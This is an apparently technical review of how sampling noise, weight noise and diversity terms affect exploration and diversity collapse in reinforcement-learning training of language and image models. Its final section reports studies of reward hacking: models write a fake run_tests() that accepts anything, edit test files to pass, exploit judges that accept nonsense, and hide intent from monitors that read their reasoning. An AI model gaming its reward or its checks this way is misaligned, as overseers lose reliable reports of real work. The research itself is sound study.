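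Now suppose that random changes to the weights produce a model that strongly prefers the method in one case out of ten. That model chooses it 90% of the time, and the other nine hardly ever do. The average at each point is still about 10%, but about 6% of answers now use the method throughout. This is the case for adding noise to the weights, the approach of *Learning to Explore with Parameter-Space Noise*, whose method is called PSN-RLVR. At the start of each training iteration, it draws a perturbed copy of the weights,

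$$\tilde\theta = \theta + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

and keeps $\tilde\theta$ fixed while the model writes complete rollouts. If every rollout in a group comes from the same perturbed copy, as this schedule implies, the differences within the group still come from token sampling. The weight noise changes which approaches the whole group tends to try.

#### Correcting the mismatch

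The trainer updates the original weights using text from the perturbed ones, so it has the mismatch problem described in section 3. PSN-RLVR uses the importance weights from that section but caps each one at C:

$$w = \min\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(\text{token})}{\pi_{\tilde\theta}(\text{token})},\; C\right)$$

Truncated importance sampling weights each token by the ratio of its probability in the original model to its probability in the perturbed model, up to a cap. If a token has a probability of 10% in the original model and 1% in the perturbed one, the ratio is 10, but the cap stops that token from dominating the update. This method raised average pass@256 from 74.3% to 76.9%.

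A similar correction was counterproductive in SCOPE-RL, but here the mismatch affects every rollout, including the failures.

#### Setting the amount of noise

Noise worked best in the multilayer perceptron blocks, the parts of the network that process each token's representation separately. A standard deviation of 0.004 or 0.005 gave the best balance between pass@1 and pass@256. Raising it to 0.006 improved pass@256 but lowered pass@1.

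The most successful version adjusts the noise level $\sigma$ before each batch. The unperturbed model writes two trial answers per problem, and the trainer measures how similar they are and how confident the model was. If the two measures add up to more than their past average, the model probably needs more exploration, so the trainer raises $\sigma$. Otherwise it lowers $\sigma$. The trial answers slow training by about 8%. An alternative used the KL divergence from the previous batch, but its adjustments came one batch late. The table gives averages over five math benchmarks for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

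| Training | Pass@2 | Pass@4 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 42.7% | 48.7% | 74.7% |
| Fixed weight noise | 43.6% | 50.0% | 77.1% |
| Noise adjusted after each batch | 42.5% | 48.7% | 75.1% |
| Noise adjusted before each batch | 44.1% | 50.6% | 79.5% |

In a smaller test on Qwen3-4B-Base, fixed noise lowered pass@1 from 33.8% to 31.9% and raised pass@256 only from 72.0% to 72.5%. The ICML 2026 version of the paper adds tests on Llama-3.1 and on science and coding problems.

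#### Does it beat a higher temperature?

The paper also compares weight noise with the best of several training temperatures between 1.0 and 1.7. It argues that weight noise helps more on longer answers, where independent token choices have more chances to disrupt the reasoning.

| Benchmark | Average answer length (tokens) | Pass@256, weight noise | Pass@256, best training temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
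| AMC 2023 | 738 | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 923 | 80.1% | 77.9% |
| AIME 2025 | 1,030 | 62.2% | 61.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 1,978 | 81.6% | 72.7% |

The trend comes almost entirely from the 2024 AIME, where 8.9 points is fewer than three problems. Weight noise had hardly any advantage on the 2025 AIME. The method looks promising because it did at least as well as temperature on all four benchmarks, but the explanation about length needs better evidence.

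On some 2024 AIME problems, the original model failed all 300 attempts, while the PSN-RLVR model succeeded at least once. A review assisted by Google's Gemini model found that the successful answers typically used approaches missing from the original model's attempts. This is consistent with the model gaining new abilities, but the original model could have had a success rate of up to about 1% and still failed all 300 times. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the noise rather than from reinforcement learning in general.

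### What can pass@k get wrong?

Much of this dispute relies on pass@k with a large k, where lucky guesses become a serious problem. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve 64% of the problems within 1,024 attempts and almost all of them within 8,192. Models don't usually guess like that, but if one attempt in ten ended in a random guess, a model given 8,192 attempts would have a 56% chance of getting the right answer to a problem it couldn't otherwise solve.

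A model whose wrong answers vary is more likely to reach the correct answer by chance than one that repeats the same wrong answer 8,192 times. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, 16 attempts at an AIME problem produced 9.4 different final answers from the base model and 8.0 from the trained one. So when a base model catches up at a very large k, some of the gain may come from more varied mistakes. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that checkers often examine only the final answer, and that even rare false acceptances matter with this many attempts. Requiring valid reasoning as well would reduce the number of lucky guesses counted as correct.

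Answer format mostly distorts pass@k at small k. If a base model often leaves out the final answer or puts it where the checker can't find it, learning the format raises pass@1 without improving the mathematics. The effect is smaller at large k, because at least one attempt will probably have the right format. The opening word can also matter. When Zhang and colleagues forced Qwen3-4B-Base to start with "Alright", as its trained version did, AIME accuracy rose from 10.0% to 13.2%, about a third of the gain from training.

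Published scores also depend on the testing procedure. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, retested several models under the same settings. A 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 30.9% on the 2024 AIME, compared with the 46.7% its developers had reported. Changing only the random seed and decoding settings can move AIME scores by 3 to 5 points.

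Memorization is harder to detect. Tu and colleagues gave models the first 80% of each problem and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached the correct answer for 58% of MATH-500 problems but for none of the 2025 AIME problems. If a model has memorized a benchmark, a correct answer among its samples doesn't show that it could solve the problem by reasoning. Memorization can also make a base model look more capable and leave less for training to add. The invented tasks avoid this problem, but they are much simpler than real mathematics.

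Nearly all of these experiments used open models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, many of them from the Qwen family, so the results don't establish a limit for frontier systems.

### How could an experiment tell discovery from sharpening?

A good test would use new problems whose answers are hard to guess, and would check the reasoning as well as the answer. Before training, researchers would sample the original model far more than 128 times, including on the training prompts, because six solvable prompts were enough to change the outcome for Qu's Gemma model. They would also test whether the model can do the individual steps. Qu suggests giving it the first part of a correct solution and measuring how often it finishes the rest. If it usually can, the difficulty is in finding or combining the steps.

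If training sharpened existing abilities, it would mostly raise pass@1 and leave success at large sampling budgets about the same. If the model learned to combine its skills, success at large budgets would also rise on problems whose steps it could already do. Skills that separate tests had not detected would be stronger evidence of something new, but such tests can miss skills a model already has. Some of Qu's models failed almost every isolated test of the second operation yet used it correctly inside longer solutions.

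Showing that noise caused the discovery also requires comparing runs that differ only in their noise and generate the same number of rollouts. If the low-noise runs repeatedly have a success rate of zero while the high-noise runs start to succeed, the noise was the cause. If the low-noise runs succeed later, the noise only made the search faster. If a larger sample from the original model contains the same solutions, training made them common but did not create them.

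## Why do fine-tuned models lose diversity, and does more noise prevent it?

When training makes one good solution common, it often makes other good solutions rare. Extra noise can slow this loss but rarely stops it, because most rewards score each output separately and give no credit for being different. Training methods that also reward difference have kept more variety, sometimes without losing accuracy.

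### Three kinds of diversity

Researchers use "diversity" to mean at least three things. The first is token entropy, which measures how evenly a language model spreads probability across possible next tokens. The second is solution variety, which is how many different methods or answers a model produces over repeated attempts at the same problem. The third, which is the usual meaning for image models, is how much the images for one prompt differ between seeds. A seed is the number that fixes the random draws, including the initial noise.

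A model can have high token entropy even if it always uses the same solution method. Suppose a model always solves quadratic equations by factoring, but at 50 points in its answer it chooses evenly between two wordings, such as "so" and "therefore". It can write about a quadrillion different texts, and its answers have 50 bits of entropy. A second model has fixed wording for each method, but factors half the time and completes the square the other half. Its answers have only one bit of entropy, but it has another method to try when factoring doesn't work. The ProRL model in section 6 became more like the first model during training, since its token entropy rose while the entropy of its final answers fell.

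*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) follows two lines of models, Think and Instruct, through supervised fine-tuning, training on preference pairs, and reinforcement learning. Diversity collapsed before reinforcement learning in both lines, during supervised fine-tuning for Think and during preference training for Instruct. Variety of meaning dropped while variety of wording held steady or rose. Reinforcement learning then made Think's wording more uniform but broadened its content on most tasks, mainly code and summarization. So reinforcement learning isn't always the cause when a finished chatbot gives similar answers, and counting distinct phrases is a poor way to check whether the answers are similar.

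### Why common answers gain the most

Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, trace the loss of solution variety to two biases. They consider a trainer that samples answers from the original model, marks the correct ones, and moves to the policy with the best trade-off between reward and a KL penalty of weight $\beta$. That policy is the tilted distribution from section 4, with the reward divided by $\beta$:

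$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,\exp\!\big(\hat r(y)/\beta\big)$$

where $\hat r(y)$ is 1 if $y$ is correct and the sample contained it, and 0 otherwise. A correct answer that the sampler missed therefore counts as a failure.

Correct answers that are already more probable are more likely to be sampled (selection bias), and they also gain more probability when sampled (reinforcement bias). In the example below, a prompt has one common correct solution and one rare one, and $\beta = 1$.

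| Output | Before training | After, if the sample has both | After, if it has only the common one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common correct solution | 30% | 52% | 54% |
| Rare correct solution | 3% | 5.2% | 2.0% |
| Wrong answers | 67% | 43% | 44% |

When the sample includes both solutions, the common one gains 22 percentage points and the rare one about 2. The ratio between them stays at 10 to 1, so reinforcement bias by itself doesn't change the mix of correct answers. When the sample misses the rare solution, the ratio rises to 27 to 1. With eight samples, the common solution appears 94% of the time and the rare one 22%. Repeated updates can compound the common solution's lead, as in the collapse cycle from section 2.

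#### The remedy

Their method, DS-GRPO, adjusts each rollout's advantage by its log-probability, in opposite directions for correct and wrong answers:

$$A_i^{\text{DS}} = A_i + \begin{cases} -\gamma_p \log \pi(y_i \mid x) & \text{if } y_i \text{ is correct} \\ +\gamma_n \log \pi(y_i \mid x) & \text{if } y_i \text{ is wrong} \end{cases}$$

Log-probabilities are negative, so correct answers get a bonus and wrong answers get an extra penalty, both of which are largest for the least likely answers. With the settings for one task, $\gamma_p$ = 0.03 and $\gamma_n$ = 0.01, a correct answer with a log-probability of −10 gains 0.3 and one with −40 gains 1.2. Wrong answers with the same log-probabilities lose 0.1 and 0.4. The method relies on the same asymmetry between correct and wrong answers as SCOPE-RL in section 3. As written, the formula also gives larger adjustments to longer answers, because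 each additional token lowers the log-probability.

That task was Countdown, in which the model combines three or four numbers into an equation that equals a target. DS-GRPO raised pass@k by about 4 points at every k. On five math benchmarks, it improved pass@1 by 0.2 to 2.9 points and pass@64 by 0.5 to 6.7 points, and it matched GRPO's 64-attempt results with 16 attempts.

Gai and colleagues also measured how far each method moved pass@k from the original model's score, in percentage points.

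| Method | k = 1 | k = 64 | k = 1,024 | k = 2,048 | k = 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +9.5 | +8.8 | +5.1 | +0.7 | −3.8 |
| DS-GRPO | +12.7 | +8.3 | +6.8 | +4.0 | +1.6 |

GRPO falls behind the original model between 2,048 and 3,072 attempts, while DS-GRPO doesn't fall behind at all. However, DS-GRPO was slightly worse than GRPO from 16 to 128 attempts. At the largest budgets, some correct answers may also be lucky guesses, as described in section 6.

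### Rewarding an even spread

DS-GRPO favors unlikely correct answers without specifying how much variety is enough. Lochab and colleagues do specify it. Their method, uniform-correct policy optimization (UCPO), aims for equal probabilities across all correct answers:

$$L = \log Z - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(u \,\|\, q)$$

Here $Z$ is the total probability of a correct answer, $q$ is how the policy divides that probability among the correct answers, $u$ is an equal division, and $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible policy is always correct and uses every correct answer equally often.

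UCPO redistributes the total positive advantage that GRPO would give the correct rollouts. Suppose three correct rollouts have probabilities in the ratio 6:3:1. With $\tau$ = 0.5, UCPO multiplies their advantages by 0.67, 0.83 and 1.5. The total doesn't change, but the least likely rollout now gets more than twice the advantage of the most likely one.

The table gives averages over five math benchmarks. None of these runs used a KL penalty toward the original model.

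| Model | Pass@1, GRPO | Pass@1, UCPO | Pass@64, GRPO | Pass@64, UCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.8% | 39.7% | 74.8% | 78.3% |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.4% | 47.6% | 79.7% | 83.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1% | 33.9% | 68.4% | 73.2% |

The smallest model gained variety but lost two points of pass@1, while the larger models lost almost nothing. On AIME 2024 with 64 attempts, the 7-billion-parameter distilled model rose from 70% to 80%, or three more problems out of 30. This is the ten-point gain that the paper's abstract highlights. Qwen2.5-7B solved four more problems than before. A rival method that adds an entropy bonus to the advantages matched UCPO on AIME 2024 with the distilled model and solved one more problem than UCPO with Qwen2.5-7B. UCPO had the best average pass@64 for all three models, but it led the runner-up by only 0.2 to 0.8 points.

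The theory also treats all answers that share a strategy as one solution, but the trainer computes the probability of each exact text, so an unusual wording of a common method could earn extra credit. To check for this, Lochab and colleagues measured what fraction of the equations in a correct answer were missing from other correct answers to the same problem. The average was 0.182 with GRPO and 0.215 with UCPO, so the added variety went beyond wording. An ordinary entropy bonus lowered it to 0.154.

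### Sampling answers in sequence

Reweighting can't help when every rollout in a group is the same. In *The Road Less Traveled*, Kang and Zhang (2025) change how the model generates the group. Usually the model generates each rollout independently. Their method, SESA, generates rollouts one after another and conditions each on the earlier ones to encourage differences between them.

The first test of the idea was a guessing game. An alien spaceship has dropped 20 treasures in different districts of China, and the model has to name a place where one landed. DeepSeek-V3.1 made 500 guesses at T = 1. It named 11 different places with one guess per response, 22 with five, and 80 with ten.

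They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the game, with a reward of 1 for each guess on the hidden list. With 16 independent guesses per update, the model found one treasure and soon named nothing else. It covered 5% of the list, and its advantages were all zero, so it could not improve. With sequential guesses, coverage reached 77%. Coverage also rose again when they restarted training from the collapsed model with sequential guesses. The collapsed model could still name other places, but independent sampling at the usual temperature no longer produced them.

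Writing 16 full math solutions one after another would take too long, so for longer tasks the model writes a series of short plans and then expands each plan separately. The update uses the probability of each solution given only the original problem, because a user won't supply the plans. This creates a mismatch between sampling and training like those in section 3, and the method doesn't correct for it.

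On three simple games, the team compared SESA with RAGEN, a standard way of training agents, with and without an entropy bonus.

| Game | Before training | RAGEN | RAGEN with entropy bonus | SESA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 9% | 16% | 15% | 34% |
| Countdown | 15% | 50% | 53% | 57% |
| FrozenLake | 19% | 21% | 21% | 26% |

The Countdown agent with the entropy bonus had almost stopped improving by step 200, and its 16 attempts were nearly identical. Sequential sampling from that checkpoint restored some variety and progress. On AIME 2024, SESA matched the ordinary method on pass@1 and improved pass@k by 9 points. Kang and Zhang didn't try restarting the collapsed agent at a higher temperature or with the policy reheating from section 3, so other methods might also have worked.

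### Images can converge while the noise stays constant

Image models provide a cleaner test of whether noise prevents collapse, because training can't reduce the noise that an SDE sampler injects. Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails* that the formula for the entropy of a denoising step, which E-GRPO also uses (section 5), doesn't include the model's weights, so training changes only the center of each random step.

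The images still became more alike when Tan and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev with Flow-GRPO. They generated 100 images for each of 85 prompts. The average difference between two images for the same prompt, measured with a vision network called DINO, fell from 0.70 to 0.54. The Vendi Score, roughly the effective number of distinct images in a set, fell from 5.1 to 2.8. The sampler still made equally large random changes, but the model had learned to steer those changes toward similar pictures.

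An entropy bonus like those used for language models should do little here, since it rewards a quantity that training can't change. In the experiment, the bonus left the average difference at 0.53. A video model, Wan2.1, also lost variety under Flow-GRPO, with or without the bonus.

### DRIFT

Learned rewards create a further problem because a preference model, unlike a program that checks math answers, almost never gives two outputs exactly the same score. The policy with the highest expected reward therefore always produces the single highest-scoring image. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ reduces this concentration on one image. With the penalty, the ideal policy is again the tilted distribution. If two equally common images have rewards of 0.80 and 0.82, the better one becomes 1.02 times as likely as the other at $\beta$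 = 1, 7.4 times as likely at 0.01, and about 485 million times as likely at 0.001.

The DRIFT method makes three changes to GRPO. It generates twice as many images as it needs and trains on a subset of similar images, which usually excludes those with extreme rewards. It adds random noise to the numerical representation of the prompt, mostly in the early denoising steps. It also gives each image a bonus for differing from the rest of its group.

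The table shows results with PickScore as the reward, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. DreamSim is another vision network for comparing images.

| Method | SD 1.5: reward | SD 1.5: DreamSim diversity | SD 1.5: Vendi Score | SD 3.5 M: reward | SD 3.5 M: DreamSim diversity | SD 3.5 M: Vendi Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.27 | 0.75 | 79.0 | 0.17 | 0.65 | 72.7 |
| GRPO | 0.59 | 0.38 | 36.9 | 0.74 | 0.38 | 36.2 |
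| GRPO with KL penalty | 0.55 | 0.42 | 43.7 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 39.1 |
| DRIFT | 0.92 | 0.57 | 44.9 | 0.91 | 0.47 | 44.0 |

DRIFT kept more variety than either form of GRPO and earned a much higher reward, but it still lost a large part of the original variety. DreamSim overstates the improvement in diversity, because DRIFT's bonus uses it during training. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, DRIFT beat GRPO with a KL penalty by 37% on DreamSim diversity but by only 3% on the Vendi Score. DRIFT also generated twice as many candidates, which may account for some of its gain in reward.

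Liu, Li and colleagues also present a proof that the diversity bonus doesn't change which policy is best. This is hard to reconcile with their formula. In it, the bonus for a complete run reduces to the diversity of the finished image, so a policy that draws varied images earns a larger bonus than one that repeats itself. If the bonus left the best policy unchanged, that policy would still repeat one image.

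The prompt noise, the part of DRIFT closest to ordinary exploration noise, increased diversity by 3% to 15% at equal reward, depending on the measure. Adding the same noise at test time to a model trained without it had no noticeable effect.

#### Extreme rewards: keep or discard?

The team compared training on its chosen images, which had less extreme rewards, with training on a subset whose rewards were widely spread. At the same reward, training on the chosen images preserved 9% to 31% more diversity. This seems to conflict with ExploreNet's test in section 5, where training on the widest spread of rewards gave the best score.

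ExploreNet measured the reward after training, while DRIFT measured how much variety remained when the reward reached a given level. A wide spread could speed up learning and still make the model lose more variety for each unit of reward. The experiments also used different scorers. GenEval2 checks for specific objects and positions, so a very high score usually means that the image is correct, whereas an unusually high PickScore may just reflect a style that the preference model scores highly.

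Liu, Li and colleagues attribute the lost diversity to the size of the spread in rewards, which they say produces large gaps in probability. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which cancels the size of the spread, so its shape probably matters more. With rewards of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9, the best image gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58, so the model moves toward only that image. With evenly spaced rewards, whether close together or far apart, the advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, so the model moves toward two images. If so, a trainer could keep a wide spread and drop only the lone outliers, though neither team tested that.

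### Repairing a collapsed image model

In *ReNFT*, Bao, Wen and colleagues (2026) try to restore variety to a model that has already collapsed, without losing its reward. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with DiffusionNFT, which injects no noise. Each image still began from its own random array, but the trained model turned different arrays into similar pictures. On counting prompts, for example, it settled on plain white backgrounds, which make objects easier to count.

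For each prompt, ReNFT generates two images from the same initial noise. The collapsed model performs two of every three denoising steps for both. For one image, the original model performs the remaining steps, which restores some of the lost diversity. For the other, the collapsed model performs them without the prompt, which reveals the patterns it produces regardless of the prompt. The original reward determines which image the model should move toward and which it should move away from. When PickScore is the reward, an extra rule ensures that at least half of the preferred images are ones the original model helped generate.

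The method also uses training prompts that are as different as possible from the images the collapsed model generates without a prompt. With random prompts, diversity rose briefly and then fell below its starting level.

| Model | PickScore | DreamSim diversity (PickScore run) | GenEval | DreamSim diversity (GenEval run) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.73 | 0.242 | 65.4% | 0.339 |
| DiffusionNFT | 23.51 | 0.119 | 94.6% | 0.149 |
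| ReNFT, after 50 repair steps | 23.26 | 0.189 | 93.7% | 0.231 |

The repair recovered roughly half of the lost diversity and kept about 99% of the trained model's score. In the PickScore run, diversity peaked around step 35 and then began to fall, so a longer repair might have recovered less.

Bao and colleagues conclude that collapse suppresses the alternatives without deleting them. Their setup almost guarantees this, because they trained only a small set of added weights and used the intact original weights in the repair. The treasure-hunt experiment is better evidence, because the collapsed model recovered without using its earlier version.

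### Noise, KL penalties and diversity terms compared

Tan and colleagues tested several remedies on FLUX.1-dev. Their own version of an entropy bonus uses an image encoder to measure how much each step's injected noise changes the picture's recognizable content, and adds this measure to the reward. The rows below use PickScore's encoder for the bonus, so the two diversity measures, which use DINO, are independent of it.

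| Method | PickScore | ImageReward | Difference between images | Vendi Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.226 | 1.09 | 0.70 | 5.1 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.243 | 1.38 | 0.54 | 2.8 |
| With KL penalty | 0.233 | 1.29 | 0.61 | 3.6 |
| With ordinary entropy bonus | 0.240 | 1.36 | 0.53 | 2.7 |
| With perceptual bonus, weight 0.05 | 0.240 | 1.45 | 0.66 | 4.1 |
| With perceptual bonus, weight 0.10 | 0.235 | 1.34 | 0.78 | 6.4 |

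The KL penalty recovered less than half of the lost variety and erased more than half of the gain in PickScore. The perceptual bonus did better on every measure at either weight. The comparison somewhat favors the bonus, because the team tried several weights for it but only one, 0.001, for the KL penalty.

In a theoretical study of planning tasks, *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025), diversity kept falling without a KL penalty. With the penalty, the model retained some diversity but had lower training accuracy. This tradeoff is worthwhile if the original model is already capable, but not if it is weak.

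A small penalty may preserve very little diversity. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers what happens when the network can't represent the tilted distribution exactly and training can only approximate it. Suppose one policy is correct 98% of the time and has a divergence of 1 from the original, while another is correct 99% of the time but uses a single method and has a divergence of 5. Training favors the narrow policy whenever $\beta$ is below 0.0025, because its extra percentage point of accuracy then outweighs its larger penalty.

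The trainer also computes the penalty only on outputs that the policy still produces. Liu, Li and colleagues note that once the policy stops generating a kind of image, the penalty's pull back toward it fades. According to the review of earlier work in *SAGE* (2026), loosening or removing the penalty can improve coverage, as measured by pass@k, but it often makes training unstable, leads to reward hacking or lowers pass@1. A strong penalty keeps a model within its old range of outputs, which is a drawback if the useful alternatives lie outside it.

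Extra noise keeps rare solutions in the samples for longer, so they have more chances to earn a reward before they disappear. When several answers tie for the best reward, this can determine how many survive a run of limited length. But unlike a term that rewards variety, noise doesn't change which policy scores best. When one output scores slightly higher than the rest, more noise may help the trainer find it sooner. In section 3, changing the temperature of all the rollouts shifted the decline in entropy without stopping it.

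Diversity terms can lower image quality. A blurry or nonsensical image differs from the rest of its group and could earn a large bonus, so DRIFT caps the bonus. In the table above, doubling the weight of the perceptual bonus made the images more varied than the original model's but lowered both quality scores.

### When concentration is useful

Many tasks have only one right answer, or a user who will read only one. Variety among correct answers has little value for these tasks, and the extra randomness can produce more wrong ones. Gai and colleagues counted the distinct correct solutions per problem in four tasks, then measured how an ordinary entropy bonus changed pass@8.

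| Task | Average number of correct solutions | Change in pass@8 from an entropy bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 1.5 | −9.0% |
| Math | 3.7 | −6.0% |
| Countdown with three numbers | 6.5 | +1.0% |
| Countdown | 15.7 | +3.4% |

Knights and Knaves is a logic puzzle about who is lying, and most of its problems have one or two solutions. The entropy bonus did the most harm on this task, even though pass@8 allows eight attempts and so favors variety more than a single attempt would. An entropy penalty improved results on the math problems. The tasks fall in the expected order, but four are too few to locate the point where a bonus starts to help.

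The best argument for variety when one answer would do is that circumstances change, as Lochab and colleagues point out. Suppose a model knows four correct methods and one later becomes unusable, perhaps because a software library is withdrawn. A model that used all four equally still succeeds 75% of the time without retraining. A model that always used the same method either loses nothing or fails completely, depending on which method is gone. On a fixed benchmark this risk doesn't exist, and the narrower model may well score higher.

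## How does sampling randomness affect whether a language model learns to cheat its reward?

Reinforcement amplifies a loophole in the reward in the same way as any other behavior that scores well. A rollout hits on the loophole by chance and earns a positive advantage, and the update makes the loophole slightly more common in the next round of sampling. The discovery formula from section 2 gives the chance that an exploit appears in a group at all, so more samples or more noise can make a model start cheating sooner. Whether randomness also affects if the model ends up cheating depends largely on how honest answers score in comparison. (Image generators hack their rewards too, as section 9 describes.)

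### From accident to habit

Prime Intellect, a company that hosts model training, reports a simple demonstration in *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026). Its researchers asked a 1-billion-parameter Llama model for stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded it for using one arbitrary word, which they changed for each run.

| Rewarded word | Stories containing it before training | Steps until half of stories contained it |
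|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |

"Tuesday" had reached 47.7% when its run stopped at step 100. With 128 stories per step, it would at first have appeared in only about one step in five. The three lowest rates match one, two and three appearances in 640 samples, so they are rough estimates.

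Prime Intellect concludes that no level of rarity makes a hack safe. The runs support this for hacks that appear about once in 600 attempts, but a 100-step run produces only 12,800 stories, so an exploit with a one-in-a-million probability would have about a 1% chance of appearing even once.

When a model first starts exploiting flaws in its reward, its reasoning may not mention cheating. For *reward hacking indicators*, researchers at EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI lab, fine-tuned the open model GPT-OSS-20b on coding problems whose checkers had deliberate flaws. The model exploited a flaw in about 0.03% of attempts at the first checkpoint and 61% at the last. Its reasoning contained no words such as "cheat" or "bypass" in three of the four exploits found at an early checkpoint, but in only 17% of the 192 found at a later one. A monitor that searches for stated intent would therefore miss most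 exploits while they are still rare. However, the team used supervised fine-tuning on examples of exploits, so the pattern may differ under reinforcement learning.

### Which loophole comes first

Some language models that act as judges accept nonsense such as a lone "{" as a correct answer. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predict which of these flaws a policy will exploit first from a quantity they call exposure:

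$$\text{exposure} = N \, p \, f$$

Here $N$ is the number of rollouts per training step, $p$ is how often the policy produces the pattern, and $f$ is how often the judge accepts it. Exposure is therefore the expected number of times the pattern is rewarded per step.

The team trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with 256 rollouts per step. Without intervention, only 19 of 174,760 answers matched any of the 14 exploit types they tracked, and no exploit became common within 300 steps. They therefore first fine-tuned the model on its own correct answers, with about a quarter replaced by exploits. An exploit then became common in 12 of the main runs, and the first to do so always had the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone predicted the first exploit in only six of those runs.

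Each exploit was rewarded between 234 and 804 times before its frequency rose sharply. A pattern that appears in 4% of rollouts and fools the judge 60% of the time would be rewarded about six times per step, so it would pass 500 rewards in roughly 80 steps even if it didn't become more common. At 0.3% of rollouts, the same pattern would be rewarded only about 140 times in 300 steps.

If this account is right, a higher training temperature should speed up the discovery of short exploits. If an exploit depends on one unusual token with a probability of 0.1% at T = 1, raising T to 1.2 roughly triples that probability, to about 0.32%. An exploit that needs a long, exact piece of code might become rarer, because more attempts would contain errors. Temperature could therefore affect both which loophole the model finds first and how soon it becomes common. Lyu and colleagues kept T at 1 and G at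 8, so they did not test this.

### Predicting when hacking takes over

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) defines the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the rollouts hack. Most of its experiments used programming problems with one loophole. The prompt says that a function called `run_tests()` will check the program but doesn't show the function. A model can earn the full reward by writing its own `run_tests()` that accepts anything.

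SimHack predicts the onset without training the model in question. For each problem, it tracks the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and anything else, starting from estimates based on 1,024 samples per problem. At each simulated step, it draws as many outcomes as the real trainer would draw rollouts and computes their advantages within each group. It then updates the probabilities for every problem, including those that weren't in the batch. In simplified form, the update is

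$$S_{t+1} \propto \alpha(B_t) \odot S_t + \beta(B_t)$$

where $S_t$ holds the probabilities and $B_t$ the sampled outcomes. The term $\alpha$ strengthens or weakens tendencies a problem already has, and $\beta$ adds new ones, so a hack on one problem can spread to others. The simulator learns both terms from a few real training runs. Repeating the simulation gives a range of possible onset times, since each repetition draws different samples.

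Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to 10 runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict eight training setups for a 4-billion-parameter one. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual onsets was 0.85. For comparison, using five real runs of each setup to predict five others gave an average error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67.

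Both methods have zero error for one setup, probably because its low learning rate kept hacking below half until the end of every run. Without that setup, the errors would be 12.9% and 26.9%. The comparison also directly shows the effect of chance, since the two sets of five runs had the same settings but different random seeds, and their median onsets differed by about a quarter.

#### What delayed hacking

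The order of the training problems made a large difference. Deng and colleagues used the simulator to choose four orderings from hand-designed candidates. In real training, hacking began 96.6% later on average with these orderings than with four standard ones. Before hacking began, the models also solved 4.7% more problems honestly, in relative terms. Ordering problems from easy to hard led to earlier hacking than many of the alternatives, possibly because it groups the hard problems, where honest successes are rare, late in training.

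Raising the group size G from 16 to 32 or 64 could also make the onset earlier, which fits the idea that larger groups find rare exploits sooner. But each step still used 16 problems, so a run with G = 64 generated four times as many rollouts per step as a run with G = 16. An onset that comes after fewer steps may still take just as many rollouts.

A policy that hacked more often before training did not always reach the onset sooner. This doesn't contradict the exposure result, because Lyu and colleagues compared exploits within the same run, whereas SimHack compares different starting policies. Those policies can also differ in how well they solve the problems honestly, and honest solutions compete with the hack for reinforcement.

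### When a model needs examples first

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) turns the Countdown arithmetic game from section 7 into a coding task. The model receives one file that states the problem and another that tests the answer, and it can edit both. It earns the reward if the test passes, even if it has changed the test or the problem.

The team trained eight models with GRPO on this task. Only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. The other six got better at the arithmetic. The experiment doesn't show whether those six never sampled the exploit or sampled it too rarely to compete with honest solutions.

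The team then took the models that hadn't cheated and fine-tuned them on 15,599 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, about 1.2% of which cheated. The models still almost never cheated when reinforcement learning began, but during training their cheating rate peaked between 80% and 90% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero, and two smaller models stayed below 20%.

Another test kept the fine-tuning data at 2,000 examples and varied the share that cheated between 5%, 10% and 20%. A larger share led to earlier hacking. Llama-3.2-3B ended with a hacking rate near 80% in every case, so the share affected only the timing for that model. Qwen2.5-3B ended at about 19% with the smallest share and around 50% with the larger ones, although a longer run might have closed that gap.

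#### Temperature at test time

Khalifa and colleagues also tested two models at different temperatures after training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had seen examples, hacked 96.3% of the time with greedy decoding (T = 0) and 85.0% at T = 1. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned through reinforcement alone, hacked 60.7% of the time with greedy decoding and 60.0% at T = 1. These results are for temperature during testing, so they don't show how temperature during training affects the discovery of a hack.

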